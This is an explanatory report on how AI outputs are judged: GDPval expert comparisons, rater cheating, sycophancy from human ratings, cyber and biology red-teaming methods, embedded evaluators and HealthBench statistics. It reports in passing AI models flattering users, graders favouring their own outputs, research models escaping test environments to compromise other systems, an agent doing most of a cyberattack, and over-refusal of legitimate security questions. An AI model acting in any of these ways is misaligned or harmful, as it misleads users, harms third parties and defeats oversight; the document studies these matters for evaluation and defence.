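GDPval measures whether professionals prefer an AI system's work to another professional's. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it considered occupations whose tasks are at least 60% digital and chose those with the highest total wages. The 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, software developers, film editors, social workers and shipping clerks. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

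The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI released the prompts and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and used these 220 tasks for its main results. Each task contains a request, usually with files to work from, and the finished product a professional made in response. Tasks in the released set take a professional nearly seven hours on average.

Other experts from the same occupation do the grading. They see the request and files, then rank two or more unlabeled finished products and explain their choice. A comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI had each model attempt every task three times and had three experts grade each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or nearly a full working year for one person at one hour each.

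The comparison was not perfectly blind. OpenAI removed model names from the files but did not change the style. Its own models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert who noticed these patterns could have guessed which product came from a machine.

### How far the experts agreed

Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict as 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For one pair of experts judging the same attempt,

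agreement = 1 − |first expert's score − second expert's score|

Two experts score 0 for agreement if they choose opposite sides and 0.5 if only one of them calls a tie. The average agreement was 71%.

This figure includes agreement by chance. Two people choosing at random between evenly matched products, with no ties, would agree half the time, so 71% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.4. That is within the range of the relevance assessors described earlier, even though the experts here were experienced professionals who spent an hour on each comparison. Chance agreement is higher when one side nearly always wins, which may partly explain why the experts agreed most about the weakest models. OpenAI's researchers attribute that pattern to weaker models' work being easier to tell from a person's.

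Disagreement also pulls the scores towards the middle. Suppose one product is always truly better and each expert identifies it 82% of the time, independently of the others. Two experts would then agree about 71% of the time. A model that was better on every task would win only 82% of comparisons, and one that was better on 30% of tasks would win about 37%. In reality, experts agree more when the difference is obvious, and some disagreements reflect legitimate differences in taste. Still, small gaps between scores may reflect larger gaps in quality.

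OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than they agreed with each other. With the same rough correction for chance, its kappa would be about 0.3. Agreement was lower on output from the more capable OpenAI models, and the researchers point to evidence that models tend to favour their own output. The grader and the models it judges may therefore share errors, here in whole reports and spreadsheets. The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from automated grading, some because the grader had no internet access and others because it could run only one programming language. OpenAI offers the grader as a cheaper aid and still recommends expert comparison.

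### What the scores show

Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in the 2025 results, and the experts judged its work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gave much higher figures for newer models.

| Model | Wins or ties against a professional |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (April 2026) | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 80.3% |
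| GPT-5.4 (April 2026) | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 84.9% |

The progress is large, but comparing the two years exactly requires the same kind of grader in both. According to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced its later model GPT-6 Astra.

A score of 84.9% means that experts preferred the model's version or saw no difference in 84.9% of comparisons, not that 84.9% of the work was correct. Experts care about appearance as well as accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. OpenAI raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points with a prompt that told it to check its files carefully, look at each page as an image and avoid odd characters. The share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. A client would value tidier slides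 too, but the higher win rate is little evidence that the analysis on them improved.

The win rate also counts a slightly dull report and a dangerous one as the same loss. OpenAI therefore asked other experts to review a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost. They rated about 29% of its versions bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23% of cases, they disagreed with the first expert and preferred GPT-5's version to the professional's. Most of the rest were usable but weaker than the professional's. For a hospital or law firm, the catastrophic 3% may matter more than the overall score.

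GDPval's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. The model gets all the context in one message, cannot ask questions, and never has to use a company's own software or deal with colleagues. In a separate experiment, OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their length by leaving out details such as where to find the data, and GPT-5 did worse.

The choice of occupations is also open to dispute, and it matters because experts can judge only the tasks they are given. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that a benchmark for frontier models should not follow shares of GDP, because they expect AI revenue to concentrate in fields where high capability pays best. Their benchmark covers areas such as biology, law, chip design and cybersecurity and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% on it in November 2026. The two tests measure different things, so this score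 does not contradict the 84.9%.

### The cost of an expert's opinion

GDPval also shows how much time checking adds to a task. In the released tasks, a professional took an average of 404 minutes to do the job and 109 minutes to review an attempt for the first time. GPT-5 did the job in about 4.5 minutes, 90 times faster than the professional.

Suppose the professional lets GPT-5 try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if it is not good enough. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the expected time is

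4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The process is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If the success rate rose to 85% and nothing else changed, the expected time would fall to about 174 minutes, of which 109 would be review. Better models reduce how much work people have to redo, but review takes up most of the remaining time unless it also gets faster. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their calculations probably overstate the cost, because people get quicker at reviewing and improve their prompts after a failed attempt. The calculations also leave out the cost of a disastrous mistake that the reviewer misses.

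### Raters who use AI or stop trying

Raters can ask a chatbot for an opinion instead of spending a tedious hour reading carefully. All three contractors on OpenAI projects whom Cox interviewed said reviewers were told not to use AI, and two said companies had fired people for it. One said that using AI was common and was the surest way to lose the job quickly. Mercor said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

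Catching raters who use chatbots to do their work falls largely to other contractors, who look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work. Their instructions forbid AI-detection programs, which OpenAI's projects treat as unreliable, and even Grammarly, a writing aid. Reviewers should judge the overall pattern and must not tell suspects what gave them away, because that would make it easier to hide next time. These signs may catch a rater who pastes in a written critique, but they are much less useful against one who asks a chatbot which answer is better, clicks on that one and waits ten minutes before submitting.

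A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. They were unsure whether this made any difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating.

The doubt seems to have been partly justified. Suppose 70% of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B. If one rater in ten chooses at random, A's share falls to 68%. If one in ten always chooses the opposite of what a careful rater would, it falls to 66%. A still has a clear majority, as long as several people rate each pair. If only one person does, a saboteur's label stays in the data until somebody checks it.

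AI use is more dangerous because it can push many labels in the same direction. If the raters who cheat all consult the same chatbot and it rates B higher, their labels will shift toward B.

| Share of raters who misbehave | A's share if they choose at random | A's share if they all copy a chatbot that prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| 10% | 68% | 63% |
| 20% | 66% | 56% |
| 30% | 64% | 49% |

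At 30%, the chatbot's choices reverse the careful raters' result. The developer would also have paid human wages for chatbot judgments and recorded them as human. Using those labels later to check an LLM judge would be less reliable, because the check would partly measure agreement with another model.

Working conditions probably make this worse. The contractor who shared a termination letter with Cox had turned to AI for "a little boost" and said the work brought no joy or sense of contributing to society. Three or four anonymous people cannot show how common such feelings are. But companies whose tasks require an hour of close attention have reason to care whether raters can sustain it, and dismissing those caught cheating does not make the work less boring.

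### Ratings that reward flattery

Even honest, attentive raters can teach a chatbot bad habits, because people like to be praised and agreed with. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and others at Anthropic examined a set of human comparisons and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. They also found that some people preferred a well-written answer that confirmed a mistaken belief to one that corrected it. A model trained on such preferences learns to flatter, which researchers call sycophancy.

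In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, within days of releasing it because it had become far too agreeable. OpenAI later explained that it had begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the influence of the signal that limited flattery. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a trial had liked it, and the company gave more weight to the users. Cox notes that plaintiffs in several lawsuits allege that GPT-4o's flattery contributed to users' suicides.

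Project Lily's contractors can notice excessive praise more easily than users can, because the praise isn't for them. A user who has spent three weeks on a theory of gravity may be delighted when ChatGPT calls it a breakthrough, but a stranger reading the conversation can see that the compliment is excessive. OpenAI also instructs the contractors to look for such praise, guidance that users don't get when they press a thumbs-up button.

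Raters still need to know enough about a subject to recognise undeserved praise. A contractor who knows no physics can mark down a gushing tone, but cannot tell whether a calm reply is wrong to call a user's physics theory "promising". If OpenAI trains ChatGPT only on what such raters can detect, the chatbot may learn to flatter in a calmer tone. To correct that, a developer needs physicists to read the conversations about physics, and must be willing to act when a few of them disagree with thousands of satisfied users.

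## How red-teaming firms judge harm in specialist fields

Most of what raters grade in their samples is ordinary. Developers also need to know about a model's worst answers, which may be too rare to appear in any sample that people could read, so they use red teams to look for failures deliberately. In fields such as computer security and biology, judging how harmful a failure is takes specialist knowledge, which developers often get from outside firms and nonprofits.

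### Why a count of findings is not a failure rate

A rater and a red teamer might give the same answer the same grade, but their results support different conclusions. If a rater finds 12 unsafe answers among 400 randomly chosen medical ones, probably about 3% of all the model's medical answers are unsafe. A red teamer chooses the prompts most likely to produce unsafe answers. If 12 of 400 such attempts succeed, the developer knows the model can fail in those 12 cases, but not how often an ordinary user will get an unsafe answer.

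The number of findings also depends on the red team's size, skill and time. Suppose a small team spends a week on a model and reports 15 failures. The developer fixes them and hires a larger, more skilled team, which spends a month on the new version and reports 40. The model has probably become safer, although the count has nearly tripled. Teams also have to decide whether to count one weakness exploited with ten different wordings as one finding or ten.

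Scale Labs, the research arm of the data and testing company Scale AI, gives every model the same 1,000 adversarial prompts, so the counts are comparable, and ranks the models by how many prompts produce a violation. The ranking shows which model resists these prompts best. To estimate how often a model fails in use, a developer would also need to know how often people send such prompts. If a model fails on 40% of them and one conversation in 10,000 contains one, about 4 conversations in 100,000 end in a failure. If such prompts become ten times as common, the same model fails ten times as often.

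Evidence of actual misuse has a similar limit. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that attackers had used. In 560 of them, attackers used AI to prepare for a cyberattack, for instance by writing malware. They used it in only 54 for the harder job of moving around inside a network they had already broken into. Because the study covered only accounts that attackers had used, it cannot show what share of all users are attackers.

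A single repeatable failure proves that a model can fail, but if a red team finds nothing in a week, the model may be robust or the team may have lacked time, skill or access.

### From crowd workers to experts

In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, an early large study of this kind. They paid 324 crowd workers to talk to language models and try to make them say something harmful. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success on a five-point scale. The workers made 38,961 attacks. Models trained on human preferences became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types showed no such trend.

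Crowd workers can recognise an insult or a racist joke. If a model gives them instructions for making a poison, they can see that it has complied, but few could tell whether the instructions would work, so they would probably give a confidently worded but useless recipe the same score as a correct one.

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security to test the model, because evaluating its behaviour in some high-risk areas required specialist knowledge. Their findings guided further training. For example, OpenAI collected more data to make the model better at refusing to explain how to make dangerous chemicals.

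Fifty experts cannot read every answer from every new model, so firms began recording experts' judgement in a form others could reuse. In *FORTRESS*, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) published 500 expert-written adversarial prompts about threats to national security and public safety. Each prompt has its own rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions, which a language model can apply to any reply. The remaining prompts in the full set of 1,010 are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

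An expert writing a rubric for a question about money laundering might tell the grader to check whether the reply names a workable method and whether it explains how to avoid a bank's controls. The expert has to think about these points only once, but a grader that follows the rubric will miss any dangerous answer that the expert did not anticipate.

### How Scale AI grades a cyber finding

Computer security is a difficult field for such rubrics because defenders and attackers ask for the same things. For example, a company's security team might use a port scanner, a program that finds open entry points on a network, to learn which ones to close, but a criminal could use the same program to find a way in. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI tries to distinguish helpful answers from harmful ones.

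Before testing starts, the firm writes a taxonomy of what to test and a set of scoring rules. The taxonomy covers eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Without the scoring rules, two reviewers could read the same conversation and disagree about whether there was a problem. Agreeing on the rules in advance also makes it harder for anyone to redefine a violation after seeing an embarrassing result.

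Graders then take each conversation through three steps:

1. They grade what the user asked for, from the prompt alone, before reading the model's reply.
2. They grade how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply.
3. They combine the two grades into a severity: critical (P0), high (P1) or medium (P2).

The order matters because the same prompt can seem innocent after a harmless answer and malicious after a dangerous one. OpenAI's contractors on Project Lily likewise summarise what a user wants before they rate ChatGPT's replies.

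Scale AI calls the second grade "capability uplift". Working code provides more uplift than an explanation of an attack, because the user doesn't have to write it and only has to direct it at a target. Graders score the conversation as a whole because harmless-looking fragments can combine into a working tool.

The more harmful the request, the less the model has to provide before it fails, as these cases from Oathout and colleagues show.

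| What the user asked for | What the model did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Help checking their own code | Supplied a working scanner | Medium finding |
| Help against a named target | Supplied the same scanner | Critical finding |
| Help against a named victim | Described a method | Failure, even without any code |
| An explanation of how a port scanner works | Refused | Failure, because the request was legitimate |

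Grading by topic alone would have grouped the two scanner cases together. But the distinction between them depends on what the user says, and users can lie. Scale AI ignores cover stories, so claiming to be a professional security tester doesn't make a finding less severe. Saying "this is my own code" does, presumably because it defines the task and not just the person asking. Claims about the task and claims about the person can be hard to separate, and graders who are equally expert in security could still disagree.

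Combining two grades can also increase disagreement. If two graders agree on the request in 80% of conversations and, independently, on the uplift in 80%, they agree on both in only 64%. They may still reach the same severity from different grades. Anyone relying on severity counts would therefore want the kappa between graders for each step as well as for the final verdict.

The last row of the table matters because most people who ask a model for security help are developers, students and defenders. To test for excessive caution, Scale AI writes each topic in four ways and checks whether the model becomes more careful as the risk rises. Scale Labs has also measured refusals on 2,390 real interactions from a US college competition in which students defend computer networks. These came from people doing legitimate work, so the result is closer to a rater's estimate than to a red team's findings.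 However, students in a contest may not ask the same questions as a bank's security staff.

### Six models and an LLM judge

In September 2026, Scale AI tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts. An LLM judge marked a reply as a violation if it was useful for attack and not defence, and specific enough to act on. The worst result came from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, with violations on 44% of the prompts. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the two best were below 1%.

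Errors by the judge are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Even if a quarter of the violations it found in the open-weight model were false alarms, that model would still have failed on about 33% of the prompts, twice as many as any of the closed models. The low scores of the two best models also suggest that the judge rarely mistakes a refusal for a violation. It may be less reliable on the open-weight model's replies, because deciding whether a page of code is specific enough to use is harder than recognising a refusal. People would need to check any difference of one or two percentage points between models.

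The 44% comes from hostile prompts and is not a failure rate for ordinary use. Each test prompt was also a single message, whereas real attackers can spread a task over many messages or use a coding agent, a model that writes and runs programs by itself. Oathout and colleagues cite an operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool against roughly thirty organisations. The AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work.

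Scale AI therefore recommends testing a model as a coding agent too, then having cyber experts judge whether what it built is dangerous. Experts add most to an LLM judge's assessment at this step. The LLM may classify a program as an attack tool because the code looks complete, while a specialist can run it on an isolated network and find that it crashes or that any modern system would block it. A specialist may also notice that an ordinary-looking script contains the one part that most attackers cannot write themselves. People with offensive-security skills also conduct the attacks, because a lay person would not know what to ask an agent to build.

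An expert's verdict on the tool covers only part of the risk. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that evaluators should also consider how attackers operate and what damage they could do. A tool that works in the laboratory adds little danger if attackers already have a better one. Scale AI's uplift score also doesn't measure how much easier the model made the job compared with a search engine or a freely available model. Two replies could get the same score even if only one contains information found in standard textbooks.

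### When experts cannot test the real thing

Security experts can test an attack tool on a dummy network without harming anybody, but biologists cannot safely test a model's advice by making a dangerous virus. Trying to do so could endanger people and break the law. Biology red teams therefore have to choose a proxy, a safer task that needs some of the same knowledge or skill, and explain what success at it would mean.

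One proxy is a written test, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which researchers at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and elsewhere published in 2025. Its 322 questions cover practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment has gone wrong. Virologists who answered questions in their own areas, with internet access, averaged about 22%, while OpenAI's then-new o3 model scored about 44%. This is good evidence that a model can give advice that many specialists cannot, but it does not show that a beginner could follow that advice with real equipment.

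*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this more directly in a randomised trial. In the trial, 153 novices attempted safe laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps of producing a virus. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About four people (5.2%) in the group with language models finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the other group.

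So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit. On a task that involved growing cells, 69% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The participants also used models from the middle of 2025, which are now well out of date. The trial is evidence against the assumption that a model with a high test score makes a beginner competent, but it provides little evidence about what current models could do for someone with some training.

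Experts have to decide how much weight to give each proxy, which depends on which steps of a harmful project are hardest. Suppose a project has four hard steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each, or about a 6% chance of completing all four. A model that raises the chance to 90% at one step raises the overall chance to only about 11%, while a model that does so at every step raises it to about 66%. A proxy that covers a single step could give the same result for both models. A biologist who knows which steps people usually fail at can choose a more informative proxy, though publishing the reasons might help an attacker.

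In child safety, the main obstacle is the law. Producing or possessing sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, and testing a model is usually no defence. Red teams can check whether a model refuses written requests without letting it produce any image, but a refusal does not show what the model could produce if the safeguard failed. Child-protection specialists have to judge how much this indirect evidence is worth. In November 2025, the UK government proposed letting authorised developers and child-safety organisations test directly whether models can produce such images, which would reduce the need for indirect evidence.

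Fraud also needs proxies because criminals conceal it, and reports of it often omit which model they used. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore built long tasks that imitate the stages of a fraud or cybercrime, reasoning that real offenders rarely get what they need from one message. These tasks are more realistic than a single prompt, but the results still depend on how well AISI's staff understand how criminals work.

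Scale AI argues that outside firms should build and run national security tests, and government agencies should interpret the results. Agencies that study dangerous pathogens would interpret the biology results, and those that understand offensive operations would interpret the cybersecurity results. Scale AI has a commercial interest in this system, but its argument has some merit, because an agency may know things about real attackers that no firm can find out, and so may know which proxies are misleading.

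### What a paid judgement is worth

Developers are among Scale AI's customers, so a developer may be paying for the verdict on its own model. If a firm reports that a model built a working attack tool, the developer can repeat the test, so the finding holds regardless of who paid. Payment matters more when the firm reports finding nothing critical, because outsiders have to trust that it looked hard enough and did not rate a critical failure as merely high. A paying client may also have influenced the taxonomy, and a red team will not find failures in categories it was not asked to test.

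A developer can influence even an evaluator it doesn't pay, because the evaluator needs its permission to evaluate its systems again. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that the leading companies hold the data, logs and access that evaluators need, and so largely control what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results.

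The published results are also hard to compare. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside assessments vary widely in scope, access and rigour, and the system cards that developers release with their models often omit details of the method. Companies frequently update a system without letting outsiders reassess the risk.

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the companies for reporting this but notes that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it. Testing a finished model from the outside would not have helped. In September, the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies, known as embedding.

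### The terms Anthropic and OpenAI offered

Anthropic announced its terms in October 2026. It gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company requires evaluators to be independent, so they cannot hold its shares. Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information from their reports, but Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that it cannot veto publication.

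OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of the four have described their terms in enough detail to compare with Anthropic's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A few models and selected internal tests |
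| Redaction | Anthropic can require certain redactions | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information | OpenAI can request removal of any non-public information |
| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | One report, with no results on internal-only models |

The limit on employees' statements could matter a lot. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI also may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot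 Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its working conditions an essential part of the agreement.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the limits the nonprofit accepted. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it has promised to publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about that model. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

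Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that talking to employees helps evaluators find their own blind spots. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive discussion, which could discourage employees from reporting problems.

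OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls the evaluators good choices and welcomes the programme, but concludes that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise. He suspects Goodfire's part is closer to contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

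### Access, evidence and independence

Even Anthropic's wider access does not establish how reliable a verdict is. An article from the think tank Brookings makes the general criticism in its title, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. An evaluator could spend months in a company's offices and come away with little more than the staff's assurances. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Outsiders have more reason to believe a verdict if a second evaluator with the same access could repeat the work.

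Redactions make a reviewer's conclusions harder to check. If METR concluded that a risk was low because a company's monitoring caught nearly all the dangerous behaviour, and the company removed the figures, readers would have the conclusion without the evidence. METR's agreements partly address this. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. Readers can therefore find out whether important evidence is missing, though they still can't check it.

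The review also shows that an evaluator can publicly disagree with the company that gave it access. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of July 2026 were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This disagreement does not prove that METR is independent, but an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left it out.

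The newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR could ever restrain Anthropic, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good and, in part, with the dangers of AI. Even if an evaluator refuses payment, personal ties could incline it to trust the company, or shared beliefs could lead it to overestimate the danger.

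In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight. That statement was not about the 2026 arrangement, but the difference between METR's work and an audit still applies, because a financial auditor works under legal duties that a developer can't waive, while METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent.

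In September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations proposed minimum standards in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. They also want companies to embed several organisations and let them say where they disagree. This would make shared blind spots less likely if the evaluators do not all come from the same small circle.

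Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting company Accenture is hard to reconcile with the condition about other business. Accenture will help evaluate and red-team Anthropic's models, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). But Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 the two companies formed a business group to bring Claude to Accenture's clients. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

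### Whether companies act on the findings

A sound judgement still achieves little if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors at Harvard, examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), it found no publicly documented company response that was specific, proportionate and linked to the finding.

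The 86% probably overstates how often companies did nothing. A developer may fix a weakness quietly or without crediting the evaluator, and the study would count either as no response. But outsiders cannot tell a quiet fix from no fix, so they cannot know whether the red team's work made the model safer. Casper and colleagues traced some effect on government policy for only 40 of 211 adverse findings, and just one case involved binding action.

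Legal requirements could change this. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper published by the research organisation GovAI. The paper recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way for evaluators to escalate concerns. A yearly audit may not cover a model that a company trains and uses internally between audits. Under the law, the developer also still chooses and hires the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy.

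## Using a few expert judgements to measure millions of answers

To estimate how often ordinary users receive a dangerous answer, evaluators have to check a random sample of real answers, not replies to a red team's prompts. Experts cannot read enough of these real answers to detect rare failures.

Suppose physicians read 10,000 randomly chosen answers and find none dangerous. If the true rate of dangerous answers is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the physicians can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion answers would include about 300,000 dangerous ones.

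*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure of more than 40 million people a day who use ChatGPT for health questions. If each gets one answer, ChatGPT produces a billion health answers in 25 days, and a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 12,000 bad answers a day.

When a sample contains no failures, the highest plausible rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers checked.

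| Random answers checked, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a billion answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

One physician spending five minutes on each answer would need about 125 working years to read 3 million. The calculation also assumes that the physicians recognise every failure. If they miss half, finding no failures in a sample of 10,000 answers is compatible with a true failure rate of 6 in 10,000.

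Evaluators therefore try to get more out of each expert judgement. They can give an LLM judge expert-written rubrics, or ask experts to check a small part of the judge's work and use the errors they find to correct its totals.

### HealthBench's 48,000 criteria

OpenAI took the first approach with HealthBench, a test of medical answers released in May 2025. It worked with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The test contains 5,000 realistic conversations, and physicians wrote a separate rubric for each one. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* puts the total at 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, understanding of context and following instructions.

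Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The answer's score is the points it earns divided by the total of the positive points available. An invented rubric for someone whose father has chest pain might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +10 |
| Lists other warning signs, such as breathlessness | +5 |
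| Uses plain language | +3 |
| Suggests waiting to see whether the pain passes | −8 |

An answer that meets only the first and third criteria earns 13 of 18 points, or 72%. A clear, informative answer that recommends waiting earns 5 + 3 − 8, for a total of 0 points.

OpenAI can apply the same rubrics to every new model, but expert panels are much harder to reuse. *EuroExec* (2026), which tested models on business executives' decisions, points out that a second panel would produce different numbers. The organisers also lose access to the original experts over time, so they eventually have to repeat the whole study to add newer models. A rubric avoids this problem, although it still covers only what its writers anticipated.

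The Decoder also reports that in September 2024, physicians could improve the models' answers by editing them, while answers they wrote without help scored lowest. By April 2025, it reports, GPT-4.1 and another OpenAI model, o3, outscored the physicians. These scores are limited evidence of medical skill, because physicians rarely write long replies to strangers, and a rubric rewards answers that cover many points. GPT-4.1 also graded its own answers, a kind of circularity that search researchers had already encountered.

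### As good as another physician

To test the judge, OpenAI collected 60,896 judgements from physicians, each saying whether one answer met one criterion. The physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so raw agreement would have flattered a careless judge. OpenAI therefore used a measure called macro F1. For each label, F1 is

F1 = 2 × (times both graders gave the label) / (times the first gave it + times the second gave it)

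Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, "met" and "not met". A judge that always assigns "met" gets 0.87 for that label and 0 for the other, so its macro F1 is only 0.44.

GPT-4.1, the judge, scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians. Physicians agreed with each other about as well, scoring from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme of the conversation, but that is a modest standard. If GPT-4.1 returned "met" as often as the physicians did, 0.709 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 79% and a kappa of about 0.42, close to the rough figure for the professionals who graded GDPval.

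The test also covered only 34 general criteria that applied to many conversations. Physicians wrote most of the 48,000 criteria to fit a single conversation, and GPT-4.1 may be better or worse at applying those.

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of the physicians' disagreement, which affected 22.5% of cases. A few unusually harsh or lenient physicians were not to blame, since removing the votes of the seven most extreme reduced the rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences between medical specialties were small too. Missing information mattered more:

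| Type of conversation | Cases where physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

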